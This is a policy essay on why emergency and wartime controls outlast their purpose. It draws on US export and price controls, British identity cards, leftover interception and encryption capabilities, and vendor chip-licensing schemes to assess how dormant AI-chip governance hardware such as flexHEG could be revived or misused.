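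In 1977 Congress restricted the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime, but it let presidents keep most of the same powers in peacetime emergencies under a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress also let presidents continue existing uses of the 1917 Act if they renewed them each year, and presidents kept the embargo on Cuba this way for decades.

The Korean War led to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Among other things, it lets the president pay companies to expand production and require them to fill government orders first. Congress let the Act's wage and price controls lapse in 1953 but has repeatedly renewed much of the rest. The 2018 defence act that made export controls permanent also extended the Defense Production Act's main temporary powers to 30 September 2025. The administration was still using the Act's funds in October 2026, so Congress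 has presumably extended those powers again.

Some recent uses of the Defense Production Act are close to its original purpose. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it to help arms companies coordinate production during the war with Iran (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Other uses are less obviously military. By October the administration was directing money to a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026) and to oil refining, in the hope of lowering fuel prices (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). In 2023 President Biden used the Act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their work.

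In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries, helped by an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The companies that receive the money want more of it, so the Act has supporters outside government as well as inside.

### American price control after 1945

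Price control affected far more people than export control, and most of it ended within 15 months of the war's end. Under the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, the Office of Price Administration set maximum prices for most consumer goods and for rents in many areas. The law was due to expire at the end of June 1946. Congress passed an extension, but President Truman vetoed it because he considered it too weak. Controls lapsed for more than three weeks and prices jumped. Congress then restored the controls in a weaker form.

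When officials restored price ceilings on meat in 1946, farmers kept their cattle off the market, and butchers ran short of meat just before the November elections. Truman lifted the controls on meat in October. The Republicans, who had campaigned against price control, won both chambers of Congress on 5 November. Four days later Truman ended nearly all the remaining controls, except those on rents, sugar and rice.

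In some places, rent control outlasted other wartime controls. Econlib cites New York City's system as a wartime measure that survived. Rent control harms landlords and people still looking for a flat, but existing tenants have a strong reason to defend it, and they are numerous and can vote. A ceiling on meat prices no longer benefited shoppers once the shops had no meat.

Price control returned during the Korean War, when the Truman administration imposed a general price freeze in January 1951. But the freeze required a new agency and a new law, the Defense Production Act. These controls ended in 1953.

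### British identity cards and Willcock v Muckle

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939, under the National Registration Act. The cards were linked to a register of about 40 million people, for use in national service, security and food rationing. Sylvanus Vivian, the official who designed the system, had studied the First World War card, which people had soon lost or forgotten. Agar explains in *Identity cards in Britain* that Vivian wanted the new card to have "parasitic vitality", meaning it should draw its usefulness from institutions people already relied on. He tied it to rationing, so that anyone without a card would soon have trouble renewing a ration book.

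This kept the cards in use and encouraged officials to find further uses for them. Eleven years later, 39 government agencies were using the records. People had to show a card to collect a parcel or open a Post Office savings account, and the police asked for one in routine inquiries.

The 1939 Act would expire when the government declared the emergency over by Order in Council, a formal executive order. The First World War's registration law had lasted for "the present war and no longer", and it ended with the official end of that war in 1921. In a Lords debate in July 1951, the Marquess of Reading pointed out that another 1939 law, on the courts, had an identical clause, and that the government had ended it in October 1950 (Hansard, 1951). Ministers were contradicting themselves by treating the same emergency as over for a law they no longer needed and as continuing for one they wanted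 to keep.

By then identity cards had become a national controversy. In December 1950 a policeman named Muckle had stopped Clarence Harry Willcock, a former Liberal parliamentary candidate, for speeding in north London. Willcock refused to show his card and argued in court that the emergency had ended. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment. On 26 June 1951 the High Court dismissed his appeal because no Order in Council had ended the Act (*Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*).

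Although Willcock lost, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, attacked the police in his judgment for routinely demanding cards. He said that using wartime laws in this way tended to turn law-abiding people into lawbreakers. Within a week London's police commissioner told officers to demand cards only when absolutely necessary, for example if they suspected a serious crime or desertion (Hansard (1951)). The Labour government still refused to abolish the cards. In the Lords debate, its spokesman, Lord Shepherd, cited the Cold War and said the register had helped bring roughly 10,000 men into the armed forces in the previous two or three years. The Lords nevertheless passed Reading's motion calling for an end to the cards.

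The Conservatives won the general election in October 1951. On 21 February 1952 the health minister, Harry Crookshank, announced that people no longer had to carry or produce an identity card. He estimated that this would save about 1,500 staff and £500,000 (Hansard, 1952). The cards were formally abolished on 22 May, according to Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK*.

Historians disagree about how much Willcock contributed to the abolition of identity cards. Statewatch considers abolition unlikely without the case. Ingham (2005), in *Clarence Harry Willcock*, is more doubtful because Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, had already spoken against peacetime identity cards in 1945. Egan (2014), in *Harry Willcock*, adds that the campaign lost momentum and that the Liberals left identity cards out of their 1951 manifesto.

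The judgment ended most of the policing that people resented, but the law remained until a government that disliked it took office. Convictions under the Act fell from 436 in 1950 to 235 in 1951 and three in 1952. The 1952 figure covers only the seven weeks or so in which people still had to produce cards, but at that rate a full year would have brought only about 21.

The case also made officials check whether the register was worth its cost. Agar reports that they put its net cost at £800,000 a year and its value at between £522,000 and £722,000, not counting the security services' use of it. The main argument for keeping it was that reintroducing it in another war would cost £1 million. Food rationing continued without the cards until 1954, although ministers had claimed that rationing depended on them.

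Part of the system survived. The National Health Service kept using the registration numbers to identify patients, and in October 1952 the government expected the service's own central register to cost about £150,000 a year (Hansard (1952)). But bringing back compulsory cards would have required a new law. Parliament passed one in 2006 for an identity scheme, which the next government scrapped.

### Why some controls lasted

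| Control | Who noticed the cost | Who depended on it | New threat after the war | What it took to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Exporters and foreign buyers | Commerce Department and security agencies | Soviet Union, later China | Expiry or repeal, and a president willing to let them go |
| Trading with the Enemy Act powers | Mostly firms dealing with other countries | Presidents | Cold War and economic crises | An act of Congress, which moved most of them to another law |
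| Defense Production Act | Few people | The military and subsidised firms | Repeated wars and shortages | Expiry or repeal |
| US price control | Shoppers, farmers and shopkeepers | Its own agency; tenants in the case of rents | Inflation, then the Korean War | Expiry or a presidential decision |
| British identity cards | Almost everyone | 39 agencies, with substitutes for many uses | Cold War | A government decision |

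The burden on the public best distinguishes the controls that ended from those that lasted. Millions of people dealt with price control and identity cards in daily life, and each system ended soon after a party that opposed it won an election. Export controls lasted, and few voters have ever applied for an export licence. Exporters objected and Congress loosened the rules in response, but no mass movement ever formed to abolish them.

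A new threat makes a control easier to defend but does not guarantee its survival. The Cold War gave Congress a reason to keep export controls in 1949, and Shepherd unsuccessfully gave much the same reason for keeping identity cards in 1951. Agencies' dependence on the cards did not save them either, because departments could get much of the same information from national insurance records, as Crookshank told the Commons. The health service had no cheap substitute for the numbers on the cards, so it kept them.

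Five famous cases are not enough to estimate a survival rate, but chip tracking looks much more like export control than like an identity card. Its direct cost would fall on a few manufacturers and on data centres abroad, the Commerce Department would run it, and competition with China would be a continuing reason to keep it. Rules that also limited what American companies did with their own chips would meet stronger opposition, though from far fewer people than had to carry an identity card.

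Officials could have stopped any of these controls without dismantling a machine, so ease of removal does not explain which ones survived. It matters more for whether a control can be revived. Reading suggested suspending the National Registration Act until another war, but Shepherd replied that a register in cold storage would die. People move house, so it would go out of date, and compiling a new one would take about a year. A dormant guarantee processor would not go out of date in the same way.

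## Technical capabilities that outlast the authority to use them

Repealing a law takes away officials' permission to use equipment, but someone still has to remove it. A technical control that loses its legal basis can leave behind the installed hardware, the cryptographic keys that operate it, the software that supports it, the technical standards that call for it, and the data it collected. The more of these remain, the less work a later government or an intruder has to do to restart the control.

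### Hardware, keys and data

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telephone companies in the United States, denied a licence to China Mobile in 2019. It revoked China Telecom's in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022, because it thought the Chinese government could exploit them. All three kept equipment in the country. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026), the FCC can limit what the companies sell but cannot remove their equipment or end their network relationships. Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the FCC never told the companies to take their machines out of other firms' data centres.

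The committee wants Congress to create a legal power over such leftover equipment and to pay for replacing some of it. Its investigators also found unusual internet routing around the time of known Chinese hacks. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone used the leftover equipment in those hacks.

Keys can remain valid through neglect. In 2016 Microsoft created a key for signing the digital passes that admit people to consumer email accounts. It should have retired the key in March 2021, according to *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. But Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after an outage, and its systems still accepted the old one in 2023. By then hackers linked to China had a copy, which they used to read the email of more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo,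 whose department runs the chip export controls.

An agency may have legitimate reasons to keep data after a programme ends. After the National Security Agency (NSA) stopped collecting phone records in bulk under Section 215 in November 2015, it had to keep old records as possible evidence in lawsuits against the programme.

### Export-grade encryption

For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Companies that wanted to sell web software abroad therefore included weak "export-grade" encryption, typically with 40-bit secret keys and public keys of at most 512 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher cracked a key this way in eight days, mostly using idle machines at his institute.

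Browsers and websites had to connect across many countries, so they often supported both strong and weak encryption and agreed on one at the start of each connection. In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of the export restrictions. After that, weak encryption was useful only for connecting to old programs that supported nothing stronger. Software maintainers often left it in because removing it might cut off a few users and keeping it seemed harmless.

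TLS 1.0, the 1999 standard for encrypted web connections, also listed several export-grade options. Its 2006 successor banned them from connections that used the new version, but let programs keep offering them to software that supported only the old one. The standard never required anyone to offer these weak options, so this is only a partial example of a standard preserving an unwanted interface. A standard that made the interface compulsory would presumably preserve it for longer.

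In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled a connection could make several common browsers accept a weak, export-grade key when they had asked for a strong one. In early scans, more than a third of websites with trusted certificates still offered export-grade keys, including the NSA's public site. Breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Two months later *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described a related flaw, Logjam, which affected all the major browsers and about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites.

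The researchers reported no attacks on real users, so the known damage is the exposure itself and the cost of repairs. But the people exposed included Americans, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken, and they were exposed 15 years after the rules ended. Once the flaws were public, browser makers could fix them with a software update, which would not have been possible if the weak encryption had been built into hardware.

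### The Vodafone Greece affair

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded the software in its telephone switches, made by the Swedish company Ericsson. The upgrade included functions that copy a call to a second line, which police use for court-ordered wiretaps. But Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's interception option, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis in *The Athens Affair*, so it lacked the management program in which staff enter each court order. The Greek decree that set out procedures for lawful interception did not take effect until 10 March 2005.

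Unknown parties used the functions first. Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, they installed their own software in three of Vodafone's exchanges, which sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid phones. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an American embassy employee. The government later said that the tapping had begun in June, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017). The earlier date may come from the prepaid phones, whose first accounts were set up on 6 June.

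On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson reported the unauthorised software on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal on 8 March. The next day the family of Costas Tsalikidis, the company's head of network planning, found him hanged in his flat. Nobody has established whether his death was connected to the taps, and the European Court ruled in 2017 that Greece had not investigated it effectively.

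The prime minister's office learned of the taps on 10 March 2005, the same day the interception decree took effect. The public found out in February 2006, and that December a Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. By then much of the evidence was gone. Vodafone's quick removal of the software had probably warned the intruders, and the company had also lost access records and destroyed visitor books.

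Greek investigators came to suspect the United States. In 2015 Greece issued an international arrest warrant for William Basil, whom it identified as an American intelligence official, and a prosecutor later proposed putting him on trial, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. An unnamed former American intelligence official told The Intercept, in *A Death in Athens* (2015), that the Greek government had approved NSA taps to protect the Olympics and that the NSA had promised to remove them afterwards. The official said the NSA instead "turned it off but they didn't take it away", and later switched the taps back on to spy on Greek officials. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director at the time, refused to discuss it.

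If this account is right, the affair is an almost perfect example of someone reviving a dormant capability. But the account rests mainly on one anonymous source, and neither Prevelakis and Spinellis nor the European Court identified the culprits.

With the management program, which Vodafone had not bought, an auditor could have compared the list of approved taps with the taps actually running and found any that lacked a court order. An abandoned chip control could also go unmonitored. A government that ends the programme can dismiss the inspectors and stop the audits at once, but the guarantee processors stay in the chips. A dormant control could then be easier to misuse than an active one, because fewer people would be watching it.

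### Salt Typhoon and lawful interception

The American law on interception, unlike the Greek decree, was in force long before anyone broke into the system. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the government can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024, according to a letter from Wyden and Warner, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed a major hack of American carriers by Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government.

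The Salt Typhoon hackers got into several carriers' interception systems, which allowed them to target calls by senior officials and politicians, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). American officials have said the hackers targeted nine US telecom companies and stole audio from intercepted calls and many call records. In 2025 the FBI assessed that the campaign had targeted more than 80 countries, and said officials had warned some 600 organisations that they might have been affected.

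The companies have not proved that the hackers have left, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the security firm Mandiant for its reviews of AT&T's and Verizon's networks, but she says the carriers apparently stopped Mandiant from handing them over.

In June 2022, before the Salt Typhoon hack, a report commissioned by CISA warned that American telecom networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers anywhere in the world could compromise them. CISA withheld the report for four years, and it came out through a lawsuit in November 2026, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

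The government has also been less firm about protecting the interception systems than about requiring them. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It proposed to reconsider the ruling in October and withdrew it in November. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that the agency preferred targeted rules and voluntary work with the carriers.

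Spinellis reports that the security researcher Matt Blaze had concluded from the Athens affair that interception interfaces built into networks become inviting targets for abuse. Salt Typhoon partly supports this conclusion. The hackers also exploited flaws in ordinary routers and security equipment, and carriers would hold call records even if they had no wiretap systems. Without those systems, the campaign would probably still have been serious, but the hackers would have lacked a ready-made way to reach intercepted calls.

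### A flexHEG chip after its treaty lapses

Suppose five governments, A to E, sign a treaty under which any three of them can change the rules on flexHEG chips. The treaty lapses in 2035, but hundreds of thousands of the chips are still running. The table lists what could remain.

| What remains | In the chips and around them | What a later government could do without new hardware |
|---|---|---|
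| Hardware | The guarantee processor, its interlock and the secure enclosure | Block work as well as monitor it |
| Keys | Five private keys, and the matching public keys in every chip | Sign new rules, if it can gather three signatures |
| Code | The last set of rules, and the routines that check updates and licences | Reuse old rules that engineers have already tested |
| Standards | Purchasing rules and connection protocols that expect a guarantee processor | Get the same part into new chips without a new law |
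| Data | Logs in the chips, and a registry of chips and data centres | Find the chips and demand their records |

Aarne and Petrie expect manufacturers to put the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly, so the keys would outlast the treaty unless an update removed them. If the army overthrows country C's government and seizes its private key, the chips will accept the army's signature as C's.

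The five governments also could not easily assure each other that they had stopped signing updates. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves a party approved an update, but proving that a party never approved one would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds its key. B, C and D could have signed new restrictions on the treaty's last day and kept the file for later, and A would have no simple way to rule this out.

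After 2035, the chips' behavior depends on the last update they installed. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each set of rules expires after a limited period, perhaps three months, and the chip locks if nobody has renewed or replaced the rules. To keep using such a chip after the treaty ended, its owner would need the former treaty partners to keep signing extensions, so the partners would have to keep running the control after its legal basis had gone. If the last rules had no time limit, the chip would keep enforcing them.

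The best outcome for owners would be for the governments to sign one final update that lifted every restriction and removed the need for licences. Even then, the guarantee processor would remain, and owners might not be able to take it out. A tamper-responsive enclosure responds the same way to an owner removing an obsolete part as to a smuggler bypassing a treaty, so cutting out the guarantee processor would destroy the accelerator unless the designers had provided a way to disarm the enclosure.

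Suppose a new government in A wants the restrictions back in 2040. It persuades B and D to sign a new file, but someone must also install it. A can order data centres on its own territory to do so. Owners abroad could refuse, because their chips no longer need licences and will run indefinitely on the old software. They might still install the file if it also contained a repair they needed, or if they didn't notice the restrictions in it, much as Vodafone received interception functions in a general upgrade. The final update would give foreign owners some protection but owners in A little.

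A could demand records from owners on its own territory without B and D. Petrie and Aarne want each guarantee processor to have room for months of logs, and it would keep storing new ones if the final update left logging on. A could use the registry to decide where to start, though parts of it would be out of date if owners had moved or sold their chips.

Compatibility standards that outlast the treaty could spread the capability to chips the treaty never covered. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG chips could refuse to share advanced models with devices that cannot prove they run suitable firmware. A manufacturer that wanted its 2037 chips to work alongside the installed ones might then have to include a guarantee processor, just as web programmers kept export-grade encryption to support old browsers. The final update could prevent this by removing the requirement, but its developers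 might forget to do so.

The installed hardware would save a later government several years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, from when the manufacturer starts work. In that time opponents could bring lawsuits, lobby the manufacturer or win an election, but they would have far less time if the hardware were already installed and only dormant.

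### Would dividing the keys make a dormant control harmless?

A supporter of chip controls could reply that this matters very little if rivals hold the keys. If the United States and China were both among the approvers, neither could revive the control alone. They would probably revive it together only if both saw a serious danger, and then they might be right to. This would be a stronger safeguard than most laws have, since a single legislature can usually restore a power it has repealed.

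Dividing the keys reduces the risk of misuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five governments has a 10 per cent chance over ten years of misusing its key or having it stolen, independently of the others. If one key were enough to change the rules, the risk from that key would be 10 per cent. If three are needed, the chance that at least three are misused or stolen is about 0.9 per cent. But the risks may not be independent. If all five governments keep their keys in the same type of device, and there is a 2 per cent chance that someone finds a flaw that opens all of them, the total risk rises to about 2.8 per cent, most of it from the shared device.

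Political events can be linked too. Governments that are rivals when they sign a treaty may be allies ten years later, but the threshold in the chips will not adjust to that. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group with enough votes could slow down the kind of chip or model that one state relies on, and they expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. If all five approvers had to sign every change, any one of them could block a revival, and the supporter's reply would be much more convincing.

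However, a veto would also let any of the five block a security repair. Aarne and Petrie warn that while a treaty is in force, a state could find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then withhold its signature so that nobody can change the rules on other states' chips. After a treaty lapses, the approvers would have even less reason to cooperate on repairs, and perhaps no staff to prepare them, so by 2040 the chips could be running firmware that nobody had checked for five years.

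Divided keys also protect only against people who need the keyholders' signatures. The intruders in Athens had no court order, and the management program that would have recorded their wiretaps was missing. Salt Typhoon also had no authority to use American wiretap systems. Someone who found a serious flaw in the guarantee processor might be able to control it without any of the five keys. The intruder might then steal logs or forge certificates if the hardware can only report, or stop a large number of accelerators at once if it has an interlock.

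The reply is therefore fairly strong for hardware that can only report, if every approver has a veto. It is much weaker for enforcement hardware, which needs regular repairs to stay safe. If the approvers keep making those repairs, they also keep the keys, the staff and the habit of signing together that they would need to bring the restrictions back. If they stop, they leave an unmaintained off-switch in every chip. They could avoid both outcomes only by permanently disabling the mechanism, for example by destroying the keys or a part of the chip.

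## Why chip makers might keep remote control, or refuse it

Even if governments agreed to disable a chip control permanently, they would depend on the manufacturer to do it. The manufacturer designs the chip, writes most of its firmware and, unless the law requires otherwise, decides what goes into the next model. Its engineers would understand the control better than most ministries would, and it could afford to lobby. Once the original reason for the control had passed, whether it stayed might depend largely on what the manufacturer wanted.

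Chip makers can earn money from features they switch on after a sale, so they might want to keep remote control. But a chip that somebody else can switch off is harder to sell abroad, which might lead them to refuse it.

### Selling one chip at several prices

An advanced processor costs a great deal to design and much less to manufacture, so companies like to sell one design to many kinds of customer. Suppose a chip costs $300 to make. A thousand customers need its encryption accelerator and would pay $1,000 for the chip. Another thousand have no use for the accelerator and would pay $600. At a single price of $1,000, the company sells only to the first group and earns $700,000 before design costs. At $600, it sells to both groups and earns $600,000. If it can sell the second group the same chip with the accelerator switched off, it earns $1 million, with $700,000 from the first group and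 $300,000 from the second.

Manufacturers have long sold one chip design in several versions by disabling parts of the chip in the factory. Unlocking those parts by licence is more flexible, because the company does not have to guess how many of each version to make, and a customer whose needs grow can pay for more. However, the company then needs a way to change the chip after the sale and to stop owners from unlocking it themselves without paying.

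### Intel On Demand

Intel announced such a scheme for server processors in 2021 under the name Software Defined Silicon, and later renamed it Intel On Demand. According to TechSpot, owners of fourth-generation Xeon processors could pay to activate accelerators already in the chip, which handle jobs such as compressing data or moving it around memory. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says the fifth generation had the scheme too.

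The documentation for Intel's Linux driver describes how an owner activated a feature:

1. The owner's software wrote a certificate into the processor's permanent memory. It held the key that the processor would use to check permissions.
2. The software then wrote the permission that the owner had bought.
3. The processor checked the permission against the key and, if they matched, updated its own configuration.
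4. The feature became fully available after a complete restart.

Only someone with Intel's signing keys could create a valid permission. A feature bought outright stayed on with no further payments. Intel also planned for customers to pay by use, so the driver could read a usage record from the processor.

The scheme failed commercially. TechRadar reports that cloud companies refused to pay extra for capabilities already in their processors. Intel left the feature out of its next generation of processors, Xeon 6, and archived the project's public code in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel also removed most of the support pages from its website without a formal announcement.

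Dropping the lock from new chips did not unlock the old ones. If Intel has stopped issuing permissions, any accelerator the owner had not paid for will stay off for the life of the processor. A government that abandoned a chip control without a final update could leave owners in a similar position. In 2010, Intel had tried a $50 code that unlocked parts of a cheap Pentium. It dropped that scheme after complaints, then returned to the idea about a decade later.

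### IBM's spare processors and Nvidia's leases

IBM has sold mainframe capacity in a similar way for more than 20 years. It ships a mainframe with more processors than the customer has bought and leaves the extra ones inactive. To use them, the customer orders an upgrade, and IBM issues a configuration record for that machine. The customer can usually load the record without shutting the machine down.

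When a customer stops paying, a permanent upgrade stays, but temporary capacity, which IBM can charge for by the day, lasts only as long as the record allows. IBM also sells backup capacity for disasters, typically for up to 90 days of use. If the customer hasn't switched it off by the expiry date, the mainframe returns to its original capacity but leaves in place any processor dedicated to a running job. IBM's customers include banks that would not tolerate a sudden stop, so IBM does not enforce the lock where doing so would halt their work.

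Most of what Nvidia locks is software that runs on its data-centre chips. Its virtual GPU (graphics processing unit) software divides one chip among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing the same hardware. Each virtual machine must get a lease from a licence server and keep renewing it. Nvidia can run the server, or the customer can run it with licences bought from Nvidia. Without a lease, a virtual machine works normally for about 20 minutes, then slows down, and after a day slows much further. It returns to full speed when it gets a lease.

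This resembles an operating licence, but the company's driver software enforces it, and a customer who runs programs directly on the chip doesn't need one. Nvidia also sells a subscription to a package of supported AI software. When the subscription ends, the customer loses support and the right to use the software, but the chip keeps running. In 2021 a programmer published a tool that made the virtual GPU software work on many consumer cards Nvidia had excluded. Nvidia probably lost little money as a result, since large companies need its support and would rather pay than risk a lawsuit.

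IBM's scheme has probably lasted longer than Intel's because IBM's customers find it harder to switch suppliers. A bank may have decades of programs written for mainframes. Intel's customers could buy server processors from AMD, which had no comparable scheme. Nvidia is somewhere between the two. Many developers have built their work around its software, but the biggest cloud companies now design their own AI chips.

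### What a feature lock shares with a chip control

A vendor that sells features by licence already needs much of what a chip control needs.

| Part | Use in feature licensing | Use in a chip control |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Ties a permission to one chip, so that customers can't copy it to others | Shows which chip produced a report |
| Signed permission | Turns on a paid feature | Changes the rules, or lets the chip keep running |
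| Secure boot, which starts only firmware with a valid signature | Stops owners from loading firmware that unlocks everything | Stops owners from loading firmware without the rules |
| Usage metering | Works out the bill | Counts the operations in a training run |

Repealing a chip control would not remove these parts, because the vendor would still want them. Secure boot also protects owners against malicious firmware, so nobody would sensibly ask for its removal.

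A commercial feature lock only has to make cheating more trouble than paying, and the vendor can sue customers who cheat. A chip control aimed at other countries has to withstand governments that no court can punish, so it may need a secure enclosure, which feature licensing does not require. The vendor of a feature lock also signs permissions alone, whereas a flexHEG would divide that power among several approvers. An operating licence can also disable the whole chip rather than just an optional feature.

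A vendor that already had the shared parts could add a mandated control more cheaply, and might later find commercial uses for it. For instance, it could use operating licences to charge rent for chips that it now sells outright. But it would want to issue those licences itself, so it might defend the hardware while opposing the approvers' power over it.

### China's questions about the H20

In 2025 Nvidia had a strong reason to distance itself from remote control. It had designed the H20 chip for China to stay within American export limits. The United States banned the chip's sale there in April 2025, then reversed the ban. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that the regulator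 pointed to the Chip Security Act, a bill Congress had not passed.

A summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The next week it published a longer statement in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

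Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also addressed American lawmakers. It said a built-in kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a gift to hackers, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. But it accepted optional software that users control, such as performance-monitoring tools.

Despite the denial, by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

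Nobody outside China can say how much of this was fear of a backdoor. Beijing also wanted to help its own chip makers, and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just said that selling the H20 would keep China "addicted" to American technology. Some Chinese buyers evidently still wanted Nvidia's better chips. In late 2026 Bloomberg found Nvidia's newer Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* on the technology site Lowyat.NET. A vendor therefore seems likely to lose the most sales to distrust where customers have an acceptable alternative. Even so, a bill that might never have passed gave Beijing a reason, or at least an excuse, to turn customers away.

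### How Nvidia's optional monitoring became a requirement

In December 2025, four months after its statement on kill switches, Nvidia announced software for monitoring large numbers of its chips. It described the service as opt-in, installed by the customer and unable to change how a chip works. The company mentioned temperature, power use and errors, but not smuggling. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location, a feature that Nvidia had demonstrated only in private.

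The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small program, or agent, on each machine. The chip signs measurements of its own state using a certificate stored on the device, and the agent sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia's service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. This check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper chips, which the tool monitors in other ways. The agent's code is public, so customers can see what it collects.

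Meanwhile, Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, was opposing the Chip Security Act's location rules, arguing that they might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and he admits Nvidia put nothing in writing, but his account fits the software Nvidia had already built.

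By November, Nvidia was under much heavier pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). American prosecutors were investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling to China, and the company says it follows export law. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after hearing from senior government officials, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

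A week later, and three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

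In less than a year, a product that Nvidia had promoted for preventing faults became part of export enforcement. Nvidia began requiring some customers to use software that had been optional, without changing the chips or its stated opposition to kill switches. It has not disclosed a penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, though it could presumably stop supplying them. Nvidia could also drop the requirement as easily as it introduced it.

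### When a vendor would lobby to keep a mandated control

No government has yet required off-switches in AI chips, so no chip maker has had to choose between defending one and campaigning to remove it. The lobbying on record concerns tracking and limits on sales. The industry association opposed compulsory tracking. In the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of Nvidia, accused its CEO, Jensen Huang, of having "lobbied hard to kill" limits on chip sales to China in the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

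In its announcement of 30 November, however, Nvidia supported legislation to give the Commerce Department clear authority for the department's new rules on remote access to chips through cloud services, even though these rules restrict some of Nvidia's own customers. But Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as export controls tightened. A vendor that has lost whole markets to such controls may welcome narrower rules that let it sell there again.

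Whether a vendor wants to keep a control could depend on whether removing it would lead to a sales ban. Suppose a company can sell 500,000 chips abroad at a profit of $10,000 each, or $5 billion in total. A mandated control adds $50 to the cost of each chip and drives away 8 per cent of the buyers, so the company sells 460,000 chips and earns about $4.58 billion. Removing the control would then be worth about $420 million. But if the government would ban sales to countries that buy 100,000 of the chips once the control was gone, the company would earn only $4 billion without it and would do better to keep it. In this example, the company would defend the control if removing it meant losing more than about 42,000 sales.

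Foreign governments' reactions could raise or lower these figures. China's regulator treated possible tracking as a threat, but Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to be more open about who buys its chips, to help prevent illegal re-exports. A control that reassured governments like Malaysia's could gain chip makers some sales and lose them others.

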